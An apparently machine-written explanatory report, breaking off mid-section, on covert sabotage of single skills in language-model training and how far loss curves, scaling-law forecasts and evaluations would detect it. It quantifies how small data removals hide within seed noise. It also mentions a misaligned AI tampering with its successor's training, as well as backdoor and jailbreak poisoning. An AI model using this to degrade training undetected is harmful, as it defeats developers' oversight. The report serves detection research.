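# Sabotage of single skills during AI training, and whether loss curves and checkpoint evaluations would catch it

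## What it means to sabotage one skill of a model in training

Targeted degradation is deliberate damage to one skill or field of knowledge of an AI model during training that leaves the rest of the model about as good as before. The model might write, translate and converse normally but be poor at organic chemistry or at one programming language. The usual method is to tamper with the training data. A language model learns its skills from text, so someone who can remove, reduce or corrupt the text that teaches a skill can weaken that skill. Whether the developer notices in time depends on what it measures during training.

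### Training a model and watching the run

A large language model predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word. For each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability in future. The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, in units called nats. Over N tokens the average is

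$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token is about 13.5%.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and the proportions of these sources are called the data mixture. The last part of pretraining is called midtraining or annealing. During it, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls towards zero, and the developer switches to selected high-quality data, often with more mathematics and code. In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant, first by training it on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers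 and penalises bad ones. Sabotage can damage a skill at any of these stages, but the stages differ considerably in who has access to the data and how much of it they would have to change.

During the run, the team watches a few curves. Training loss is the average error on the data the model is learning from, and every step produces it without extra computation. Held-out loss, also called validation loss, is the same error on text kept out of training, measured either overall or for one kind of text. Engineers also track the speed of the run, the size of the weight updates and the failures of individual chips, which helps them catch a run that has broken down.

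The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model at that point in training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, describes it as routine for developers to save checkpoints and record the validation loss at each one. The team can then run an evaluation suite on the checkpoint, a fixed set of tests such as multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, mathematics problems and programming tasks. These scores are closer to what people mean by a skill than the loss is. They also vary more between checkpoints, because each test has a limited number of questions and a model that can barely solve a problem may get it right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next. This random variation, which occurs even when nothing is wrong, is called checkpoint noise. To judge whether a score is low, the team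 also needs an estimate of what it should have been, which usually comes from a reference run, an earlier or smaller training run that went well.

The two main instruments, the loss and the evaluation suite, have different weaknesses. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a subject that supplies 1% of the tokens has about 1% of the weight. An evaluation suite scores subjects separately, but it covers only the subjects its designers thought to include.

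### Three forms of damage, and what falls outside them

In this report, a slice is a part of the training data or test questions that belongs to one subject, language, format or skill. Someone with access to a training run can damage a slice in three ways.

The mildest form of sabotage is a shift in the data mixture. The attacker lowers the share of one source, say from five percent of the tokens to one, and makes up the difference with other sources. Every remaining document is genuine, and the new proportions may look like an ordinary engineering choice, since teams often change their mixtures for good reasons.

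Removal goes further and takes a whole domain's documents out of the training data. Developers already filter out large amounts of low-quality, duplicate and unwanted content, so a missing domain can look like the result of an overly strict filter, and sometimes that will be the actual cause.

Corruption leaves the documents in place and their number unchanged but makes their content wrong, as when the worked solutions in a set of exercises no longer lead to the right results. A model with too little data on a subject stays ignorant of it, whereas a model trained on corrupted data may learn errors. The forms of sabotage also leave different records. A shift in the mixture changes the configured proportions, and a removal changes the document counts. Corruption may change neither, in which case somebody has to examine the text.

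All three can also happen by accident, for example through a careless filter rule or a badly converted file. A low test score will look the same whatever the cause. This makes the tests easier to design, because they can detect the damage without determining whether anyone intended it.

Several other attacks on training are also called sabotage but need different defences. An attacker can slow down a whole run by planting bugs in the software that manages the chips or by killing jobs. This wastes the developer's time and money, but the finished model has all its skills. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are quite plausible but leave them outside the scope of their report. An attacker can also tamper with the weights directly. According to the same report, this is fairly easy to spot because zeroed weights are visible and random noise makes the loss jump compared with the values logged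 at earlier checkpoints.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, a marker in a codebase or a sign on a battlefield. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so it can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. Targeted degradation doesn't depend on a trigger, so a model that never learned organic chemistry will fail chemistry questions from anybody, including testers. They only need to ask enough of the right questions, which is the main reason for optimism about detection.

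### Who might do it, and why

The argument that states would sabotage a rival's AI training comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). It considers a state whose rival is about to build an AI far better than humans at nearly everything. If the rival keeps control of that AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the state has a reason to stop the project before it finishes. Every great power can reason this way about the others, so a state that tries to become the sole owner of such an AI invites an attack, and expecting that attack should discourage it from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

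Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that runs from espionage to open hostilities. "Covert operations that degrade training runs" are near the bottom. Planted or blackmailed insiders could tamper with weights or training data, and hackers could interfere with the training process, so that the finished model turns out "lackluster". They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The operators' screens showed normal readings during that attack. The paper's most important point for detection is that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A developer who did not know how good the model should have been may attribute a disappointing result to bad luck.

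They have sabotage of the whole model in mind, but their reasoning supports sabotaging a single skill at least as well. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, and a state with that worry would get much of what it wanted if a rival's model were weak at research engineering and fine at everything else. The state would also run less risk of discovery than if it made the model worse across the board.

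Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterrence by sabotage lacks what made nuclear deterrence hold. A missile launch is unmistakable, its sender is known and its effect is close to certain. Attacks on AI projects are hard to attribute and so far theoretical, and a developer can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. A state that cannot count on its sabotage working cannot credibly threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this judges the scheme by the wrong standard, because nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation while their scheme rests on pre-emption, in which a state disrupts a project because the project threatens it. They argue that the prospect of disruption can deter even if nobody ever learns who was behind it.

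That does deal with attribution. To argue that the sabotage would work, they point to lax security at most AI companies, data centres too large to hide and fragile chip supply chains. These are good reasons to think that a state could get in or knock a project out by force, but weaker reasons to think that it could spoil a model quietly and have the damage last until release. That depends on what the developer's tests pick up, which neither side of the exchange discusses. Covert damage is also an awkward deterrent, because if the victim takes it for bad luck, it delays the project without sending a warning.

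Banerjee and Aarne also consider states the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems. They thought sabotage was unlikely given AI capabilities at the time, but expected the incentive to grow as AI becomes central to weapons. They also name insiders, who may be recruits of a foreign service, people with a political cause or people with a grudge. They include junior researchers and engineers because these employees handle training pipelines, data selection and weights every day and attract less attention than executives. An insider could cause any of the three forms of damage. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with goals of their own. Models already write code at the leading companies, and a misaligned one could tamper with the training of its successor.

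Outsiders are mostly limited to corrupting the data, because they can hardly remove what others have written or set the proportions of the training mixture. Anybody can put text on the public web, but an outsider does not control whether a developer collects it, whether it survives filtering or whether it has the intended effect. Such attacks can still work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, and so gave users a way around its safety rules. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Both attacks added a hidden behaviour, so they are not evidence that so little text would weaken a skill that the model learns from a large body of sound material.

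### The ByteDance case

Insiders have disrupted model training before. The case that drew the most attention took place at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The news portal 凤凰网 summarises the company's notice to staff of 5 November 2024 in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). According to the notice, an intern in the commercial products and technology department was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

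By October, rumours on Chinese social media put the damage at more than 8,000 graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said its online business, commercial projects and large models were unharmed (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). In late November, the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's civil suit against the intern. The company sought 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars) in compensation, another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. TechNode reported that ByteDance said it sued because the intern had repeatedly denied involvement.

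According to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板"AI教母* (2026), the court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the claim, and made the former intern, Tian Keyu, forfeit all his wages. The article relays an October 2026 Bloomberg report whose reporters had seen the ruling. By then Tian was raising money for his own company. He said in an interview that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong.

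The two versions differ on how serious the incident was, but both describe interrupted jobs and wasted computing time. The case is not known to have involved damage to a single skill. It does establish that an intern's access was enough to disrupt jobs, and that the motive was an office quarrel over resources. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) recounts how a Beijing engineer used his old login to enter a server cluster that his department had already been told to move off. He deleted 89 terabytes of his company's data, which halted its model training. Prosecutors found a different motive in his case, which was to free storage for the model of an outside acquaintance to whom he had promised the company's computing power. A court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison. Although the destruction was crude and open, it ran for 17 hours before maintenance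 staff stopped it.

### The claim that sabotage is easy to detect

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on the integrity of AI systems into sabotage and subversion. In sabotage, the attacker makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run. In subversion, the attacker makes the model serve the attacker's ends, through a political slant, a backdoor or, in the extreme case, a lasting secret loyalty. They are mostly concerned with subversion, and they hold that sabotage is "relatively straightforward to detect" by monitoring performance and running capability benchmarks.

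This is hard to dispute for a model that has become worse at everything, because its loss would sit above the expected path and most of its benchmark scores would fall together. Their reasoning about political slant is similar, since evaluators who keep asking about politics will find a slant that shows in every context. A lost skill is also consistent across contexts.

But evaluations can catch a damaged skill only if someone thinks to test it. Evaluators know that politics is worth probing, while a saboteur could pick from a very large number of skills. The example of noise in the weights doesn't carry over either, because there the loss jumps from one checkpoint to the next. When the damage is in the data, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as the main route for both sabotage and subversion, there may be no jump. From the first affected batch onwards, the model learns less of one subject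 than it otherwise would, while the overall loss keeps falling. Their claim can still hold for targeted degradation, but only if the evaluation suite includes the damaged skill, has enough questions on it to tell a real shortfall from checkpoint noise, and comes with a sound estimate of the score a healthy model would have reached by that point in the run.

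## Why the overall loss barely moves

A short formula gives the amount by which a damaged slice can move the overall loss $L$. Write $w_i$ for the share of tokens in slice $i$ and $L_i$ for the model's average loss on them. Grouping the tokens by slice gives

$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

If the loss on one slice rises by $\Delta L_i$ and nothing else changes, the overall loss rises by

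$$\Delta L = w_i\,\Delta L_i.$$

If the loss on a slice with 0.1% of the tokens rises by 0.5 nats, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token on that slice falls by 39%, which is heavy damage. The overall loss rises by only 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 nats, or one part in 4,000 for a loss of 2 nats. The table gives the rise in overall loss for other combinations.

| Share of tokens | Slice loss up 0.1 nats | Slice loss up 0.5 nats | Slice loss up 1 nat |
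|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The left-hand column may be the more realistic one for some skills, because dilution also happens inside the slice. Most of the tokens in a worked chemistry problem are ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any chemistry. If only one token in twenty depends on the skill and the loss on those tokens rises by 2 nats, the loss on the whole slice rises by 0.1 nats. Because an average can hide changes like this, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts test scores from the losses on individual tokens instead of their mean. Its method picks the better of two competing model configurations 75.6% of the time.

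### How the training loss can improve

So far, each slice's share of the tokens has been fixed. In the training loss, these shares change with the data mixture, so removing a subject can lower the loss. Suppose a slice covering one subject makes up 1% of the tokens and has a loss of 2.5, while the rest of the mixture averages 2.0. The training loss is 0.01 × 2.5 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.005. Removing the slice lowers it to 2.000, an improvement of 0.005 nats, even though the model is no longer learning the subject.

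In general, dropping a slice changes the training loss by $-w_i(L_i - L_{\text{rest}})$, so the loss falls if the missing text was harder to predict than the rest and rises if it was easier. Source code tends to be easier to predict per token. If the slice in the example had a loss of 1.0, removing it would raise the training loss from 1.990 to 2.000. Neither a rise nor a fall measures the lost skill, because the average no longer includes any tokens from that subject.

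A shift in the data mixture works the same way. Suppose a slice with a loss of 2.5 shrinks from 5% of the tokens to 1%, and the model's loss on it rises to 3.0. If the loss on the other tokens stays at 2.0, the training loss still falls, from 2.025 to 2.010. Corrupting documents leaves the shares unchanged, but the training loss then measures how well the model predicts the corrupted text, which it may learn to do well.

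Held-out loss on a fixed set of texts avoids this problem. Each subject's share of that set never changes, so getting worse at a subject always adds to the total. The dilution remains, because a subject that supplies 0.1% of the held-out tokens still has a weight of 0.1%. The set must also be independent of the data under suspicion. Teams often take their validation text from the same pool as the training text, and if the subject was already missing from that pool, its weight in the held-out loss is zero. Measuring held-out loss separately for each domain removes the dilution, but only for the domains someone has thought to separate.

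### How much the loss varies between healthy runs

A rise of 0.0005 nats is hard to attribute to sabotage because the loss also varies between normal runs. The random seed sets a run's initial weights and the order of its data, and two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model five times on 6 billion tokens, changing only the seed. The final validation losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. They calculated that the sampling error from using a validation set of 204,800 sequences was only 0.0006 nats, so a larger set would have reduced the spread very little. Higher learning rates or smaller batches made the variation between seeds up to three times larger.

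Other measurements are both higher and lower than this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, and almost as much when only the initial weights or only the data order varied. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares whole loss curves of a 124-million-parameter model. Different initial weights moved the curve by 0.011 nats on average, and a different data order moved it by 0.016. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports less variation for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separate samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation of its validation loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032, depending on the batch size and learning rate.

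In practice, engineers tolerate larger differences in loss than this. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes moving the training of a two-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory from one software framework to another. At the same number of tokens, the two loss curves differed by about 0.02 nats, which the team attributed to run-to-run noise. That difference is 40 times the effect of the damaged slice in the first example.

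If the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, as in Ajroldi and colleagues, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0038 (0.0027 times the square root of two). A gap would have to reach roughly twice that, 0.0076 nats, to look unusual. To produce such a gap, the loss on a slice with 1% of the tokens would have to rise by 0.76 nats, and the loss on a slice with 0.1% by 7.6. A rise of 7.6 would take a loss of 2.5 to 10.1, close to the 10.8 that a model would score by guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens in their vocabulary. The model would have to forget most of the grammar of the texts in that slice as well as their subject.

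All of these models are small by current standards, and developers seldom repeat a large run just to measure how much the loss varies between runs. The variation may well be smaller in large runs. If it were as low as 0.0002, a shift of 0.0005 would begin to stand out, but only to a developer who had trained the same model several times.

### Predicting the loss in advance

A developer normally trains the full-size model once, so the comparison has to be with a forecast. Most forecasts come from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the final losses of smaller runs. The best known is the Chinchilla law,

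$$L(N,D) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants to fit. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

Ajroldi and colleagues fitted this law to models of up to about a billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 0.0174 nats. A newer formula, which lets the effects of model size and data size depend on each other, reduced the error to 0.0056 nats. The loss on a 1% slice of the data would have to rise by about 0.56 nats to change the overall loss by as much as this smaller error.

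Their newer law can also be used to estimate an effect that the dilution formula leaves out. When other text replaces a missing slice, the model trains on more of everything else and gets slightly better at it. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the fitted constants imply that 1% more data lowers the loss by about 0.0006 nats. If the loss on a 1% slice rises by 0.5 nats, the overall loss rises by 0.005 nats, and the extra data would offset roughly an eighth of that increase.

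Forecasts at larger scales have been good. Marin, a team that publishes its scaling experiments, reports in its model card *About Delphi* that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast took 300 times less computing power than the run. At a loss of 2 nats, that error is 0.004 nats, still eight times the effect of the damaged slice. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) replaces the formula with a language model that is trained on the logs of public runs and uses the full list of training settings. Its errors are 20–40% lower than those of the Chinchilla law.

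For monitoring, a forecast of the whole curve is more useful than one of its end point. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, fitted a formula to runs with a few learning-rate schedules and used it to predict the loss curves of runs with schedules it had not been fitted to. Another approach dispenses with a formula for the curve and uses a smaller run as the template. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each loss curve as

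$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - L_0}{L(T) - L_0},$$

where $T$ is the length of the run, $x$ is the fraction of it completed, and $L_0$ is the estimated loss that no amount of training would remove. Every curve then ends at 1. For models of 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on chess games or small images, the rescaled curves of all sizes fell on a single line. They call this scaling collapse. When the learning rate decayed towards zero, the differences between model sizes became smaller than the differences between seeds. This is possible because each curve is divided by its own final loss. A run that is slightly unlucky tends to stay so for a while, and the division cancels the part of the bad luck that persists to the end.

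*Scaling with Collapse* (2025), by Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras, extends the result to language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincide if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and an optimiser that averages its updates over the same fraction of the run. *Abra* (2026) finds the same collapse in image-generating models from about 15% of training onwards, and also proposes it as a diagnostic.

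This method can miss targeted degradation that is present from the start of training. A run's final loss isn't known while the run is in progress, so Bergsma and colleagues divide its loss curve by the number that best aligns it with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. This removes any difference in level that is proportionally the same throughout. If a slice has been missing from the start and the overall loss is 0.1% too high all along, the divisor is also 0.1% too high and the curves still match. Damage that begins after the alignment would appear as a departure from the reference, but its size would still be $w_i\,\Delta L_i$.

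Healthy runs also deviate from the reference loss curve. In the longest Cerebras runs, the larger models drifted from it late in training because their loss on the training data improved more than expected, while their held-out loss still matched the prediction. Liu and colleagues found that a forecast can also fail because of how a run controls the size of its weights. The loss curve depended on the learning rate divided by the size of the weights, and a forecast that used the learning rate alone had errors 12.9 times as large when applied to runs with a different control method. An unexplained gap of a few thousandths of a nat can therefore have many causes other than sabotage.

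### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, came closest to directly testing how little the overall loss reacts. They wanted to save money by testing many changes to the training data in a single training run, which only works if the experiments don't disturb the model as a whole. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments inserted. One taught the model invented facts, another leaked test answers into the training data, and a third planted backdoors. Together the ten changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

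The altered model and the original had the same initial weights, the same learning-rate schedule and, apart from the changed tokens, the same data in the same order. Comparing them therefore avoids most of the noise that different seeds would introduce.

| | Original | With ten experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss (nats) | 2.6088 | 2.6100 |
| Accuracy on 10,000 held-out test questions | 55.51% | 55.15% |

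The validation loss differed by 0.0012 nats, less than half the standard deviation between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured in a much smaller model. The training losses rose and fell together from batch to batch even after 70% of the run, and the experiments caused no significant spikes. The output layer's weights also grew at nearly the same pace. In a separate check over the first ten steps, shuffling the training data seemed to disturb the loss more than all the experiments did.

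The drop of 0.36 percentage points in test accuracy is harder to judge. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results for a similar model with 1.6 billion parameters, whose last 10% of training was repeated three times with different data. Across these repeats, the average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The drop is larger than that, so it may be real, but the repeats don't capture variation from the first 90% of a run. Hardly any developer would stop a run over a drop this small. Scores on single tests move more than this without any cause. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one science test ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a run.

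The changes were less unusual than the 1.8% figure suggests. About 2.6 billion of the 3.7 billion tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the training data, and the model might have been trained on them anyway if the data had been shuffled differently. The remaining 1.15 billion or so, about 0.55% of the data, came from other datasets, were synthetic, or contained unusual features such as trigger strings and added noise.

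Some skills still changed greatly. One experiment replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic school mathematics problems. On new one-step problems of the same type, accuracy was 39.2% for the original model and 99.6% for the altered one. On five-step problems, it was 5.8% for the original and 51.5% for the altered model.

This experiment added a skill, whereas a saboteur would remove one, but the comparison also shows what removal would look like. The original model, trained without the synthetic mathematics problems, scores 60 points lower on the easiest of them, yet its validation loss is slightly better. The validation text came from OLMo's ordinary data, which did not include the synthetic problems, so they had essentially no weight in the validation loss. This example favours a saboteur because nothing else in the data taught this unusual type of problem. A skill that the model can learn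 from many kinds of text should depend less on any one source.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also checked whether the experiments affected one another. They briefly trained a checkpoint of the original model with about 1% of the data devoted to one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the others, which did not change significantly. Standard tests did affect one another. Training on the answers to the easier half of a science test raised accuracy on the harder half by 6.2 points. A change in the data can therefore leave unrelated skills unaffected, but damage to a skill that is closely related to others is more likely to show up on a test designed for something else.

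### What the loss curve does catch

Dilution is a problem only when the damage is confined to a small slice. If the loss rises by 0.05 nats on every slice, the overall loss rises by the same amount, because the slices' shares add up to one. That rise is well above the noise between seeds and the error of a good forecast, so damage to the whole model should be visible in the overall loss.

Sudden changes are even easier to detect, because the loss can be compared with that of the same run a few hundred steps earlier. This comparison avoids both the noise between runs and the error of a forecast. In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the loss was unstable between roughly steps 70,000 and 80,000, and Marin had to change the training set-up to stabilize it. Such spikes can do lasting harm. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs with different seeds usually ended at almost the same loss, but at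 the highest constant learning rates some runs spiked and never fully recovered.

A fault that affects every token can still go unnoticed in the loss curve if it is present from the first step. Foreman and colleagues had a run in which the weights of the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size, stayed at their starting value of 1. The number format could not represent changes near 1 smaller than about 0.008, and each update was about 0.000016, so rounding erased every update. The loss curve looked reasonable. The only sign of the fault was accuracy on a science test, which stayed at the level of guessing for more than 17,000 steps. The loss curve of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 also looked normal while a software fault limited the model's performance.

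Comparing the loss with a precise reference curve can reveal such a fault and show when it began. In the 1.8-billion-parameter run at Cerebras, a rise in the training loss was visible only after 90% of training, and only in the smoothed curve. Comparison with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to drift at around 60%. The team had been ready to suspect repetitive data late in the run, but the drift's earlier start coincided with a restart on a different allocation of machines. They traced the drift to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the error and restarted from a point before the drift, the run followed the reference closely.

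## How much skill is lost when its data are removed, thinned out or corrupted

The dilution formula gives the effect of a damaged slice on the overall loss only if the damage to the slice is already known. Measuring that damage takes experiments, and some of the best come from safety researchers who wanted a model to be bad at something. For example, a developer may remove text about dangerous viruses so that the model cannot help a bioterrorist. A saboteur could remove organic chemistry in the same way. The safety researchers have measured the effects of such removal, both on the targeted subject and on everything else. Their results can therefore show how damage depends on the dose, meaning the amount of data removed, thinned out or corrupted.

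### Removing a subject's documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more scientific papers and example instructions. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the team filtered out biology that might help someone build a weapon.

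The simplest filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms taken from research papers on topics such as dangerous viruses. It removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. To match the unfiltered model's token count, the filtered model trained on a little of the remaining text again. A milder variant used the same blocklist for pretraining, but in midtraining a small classifier trained to recognise the unwanted biology checked the flagged documents and let about half of them through.

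The team measured the damage with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions. The answers are harmless in themselves but close to the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt includes all four options, while in the cloze format it includes only the question, and software compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answers. Guessing scores 25% in both. Four general tests covered other abilities: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

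| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist throughout | Milder filter in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biology, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

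In the cloze format, removing the data lowered the model's score to the level of guessing. In multiple choice, the score fell by 7.6 points with the blocklist but stayed ten points above guessing. The general average fell by half a point with the blocklist and rose by 1.8 points with the milder filter. I would not read much into either change, because scores on LAMBADA alone differed by seven points between models that had no obvious reason to differ on it.

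 MMLU includes a few biology subjects, so part of its 1.7-point fall may be the intended damage showing through.

The two formats give different results partly because many of the multiple-choice questions can be guessed from the options alone. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full test. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. The multiple-choice scores in the table leave out those 405. On all 1,273 questions, the blocklist model scores 39.91% and the unfiltered model scores 52.79%. On the 405 alone, they score 49.14% and 73.33%.

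A model with hardly any of the relevant knowledge still got half of the shortcut questions right. A tester who expected a model without the knowledge to score 25% would mistake a score of 40% for partial knowledge. Shortcuts distort a comparison with the unfiltered model less than they distort the score on its own, because the gap between the two models was widest on the shortcut questions, at 24 points. Perhaps spotting the plausible option also takes some knowledge of biology.

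The filtered models also did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They had lost the facts but could still understand them in a passage, so a test that supplies the facts would miss this kind of damage.

The pretraining set held about 410 million documents, so the blocklist removed some 34.5 million. Comparing document counts by source or subject with those from the previous run would reveal a cut that large, but comparing the total number of training tokens would not, because repeated text made up the difference.

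The 8.42% figure also overstates how much relevant text there was. On a labelled sample, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, depending on the sample. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained on data filtered by a stricter criterion, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents, but they list no scores for that model. Their experiment shows the effect of near-total removal, but not how much less could be removed with similar harm.

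### Removing single tokens

Medical facts appear in news reports, novels and gardening columns as well as in medical papers. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove these mixed documents, losing much harmless text, or keep them and let some medicine through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, to try to produce a model that knew biology but not medicine.

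The researchers trained a small classifier to label each token of an educational web corpus as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. For comparison, the researchers also removed whole medical documents. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford measure the damage as a compute slowdown, which compares the computing power used to train the filtered model with the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times when medical tokens were replaced and about 30 times when documents were removed. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown is a smaller change in loss than it sounds. But the filtered models also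 scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On open-ended health questions, with another language model as judge, correct answers became ten to twenty times rarer. The wrong answers included both fluent text and loops of repeated words.

Scores in the humanities and in sciences other than biology and medicine showed no noticeable loss, while biology scores fell slightly under token filtering. This work is about as close to targeted degradation as published research comes, although the researchers were trying to make a model safer.

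The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, so a developer who tested a suspect dataset on a small model would tend to underestimate the harm to the full-size one. Token filtering also leaves the number of documents unchanged, so the document counts that would expose the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* would not reveal it. Someone would have to look at the text or count the tokens on each subject that the model actually trains on.

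The gap between 30 and 7,000 also gives a rough idea of how much a model can learn from small amounts of leftover data, because part of the gap comes from medical fragments in documents that the coarser filter kept. Rathi and Radford cite the older example of GPT-2, an early language model, which picked up some basic French from training on English documents that occasionally contained a few French words.

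### Thinning a subject out

A saboteur who controls the data mixture might only lower a source's share. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that this can reduce skill abruptly rather than gradually.

The training data mixed educational web text with biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major subject and an employer. A model can learn these facts only from the biographies, so it is possible to count exactly how many it has learned. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies.

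| Biographies' share of the training tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Cutting the biographies' share of the training data from 45% to 35% roughly halves the model's recall of them. Cutting it to 25% removes nearly all recall, so further cuts have little effect. In a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, recall rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, in much shorter runs with fewer biographies.

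Extending the small model's training from 32 to 512 billion tokens barely helped when biographies made up 20% of the data. The model still recalled almost none of them, though each had appeared about 3,000 times.

These shares are much higher than those in a real mixture, where Wikipedia may supply less than 0.1% of the tokens. They are high because a tiny model had to memorise biographies of 320,000 people at once. At a share of 30%, each biography accounts for only about one token in a million. The frequency of each fact, rather than the share of the whole dataset, carries over to other settings.

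#### Why there is a threshold

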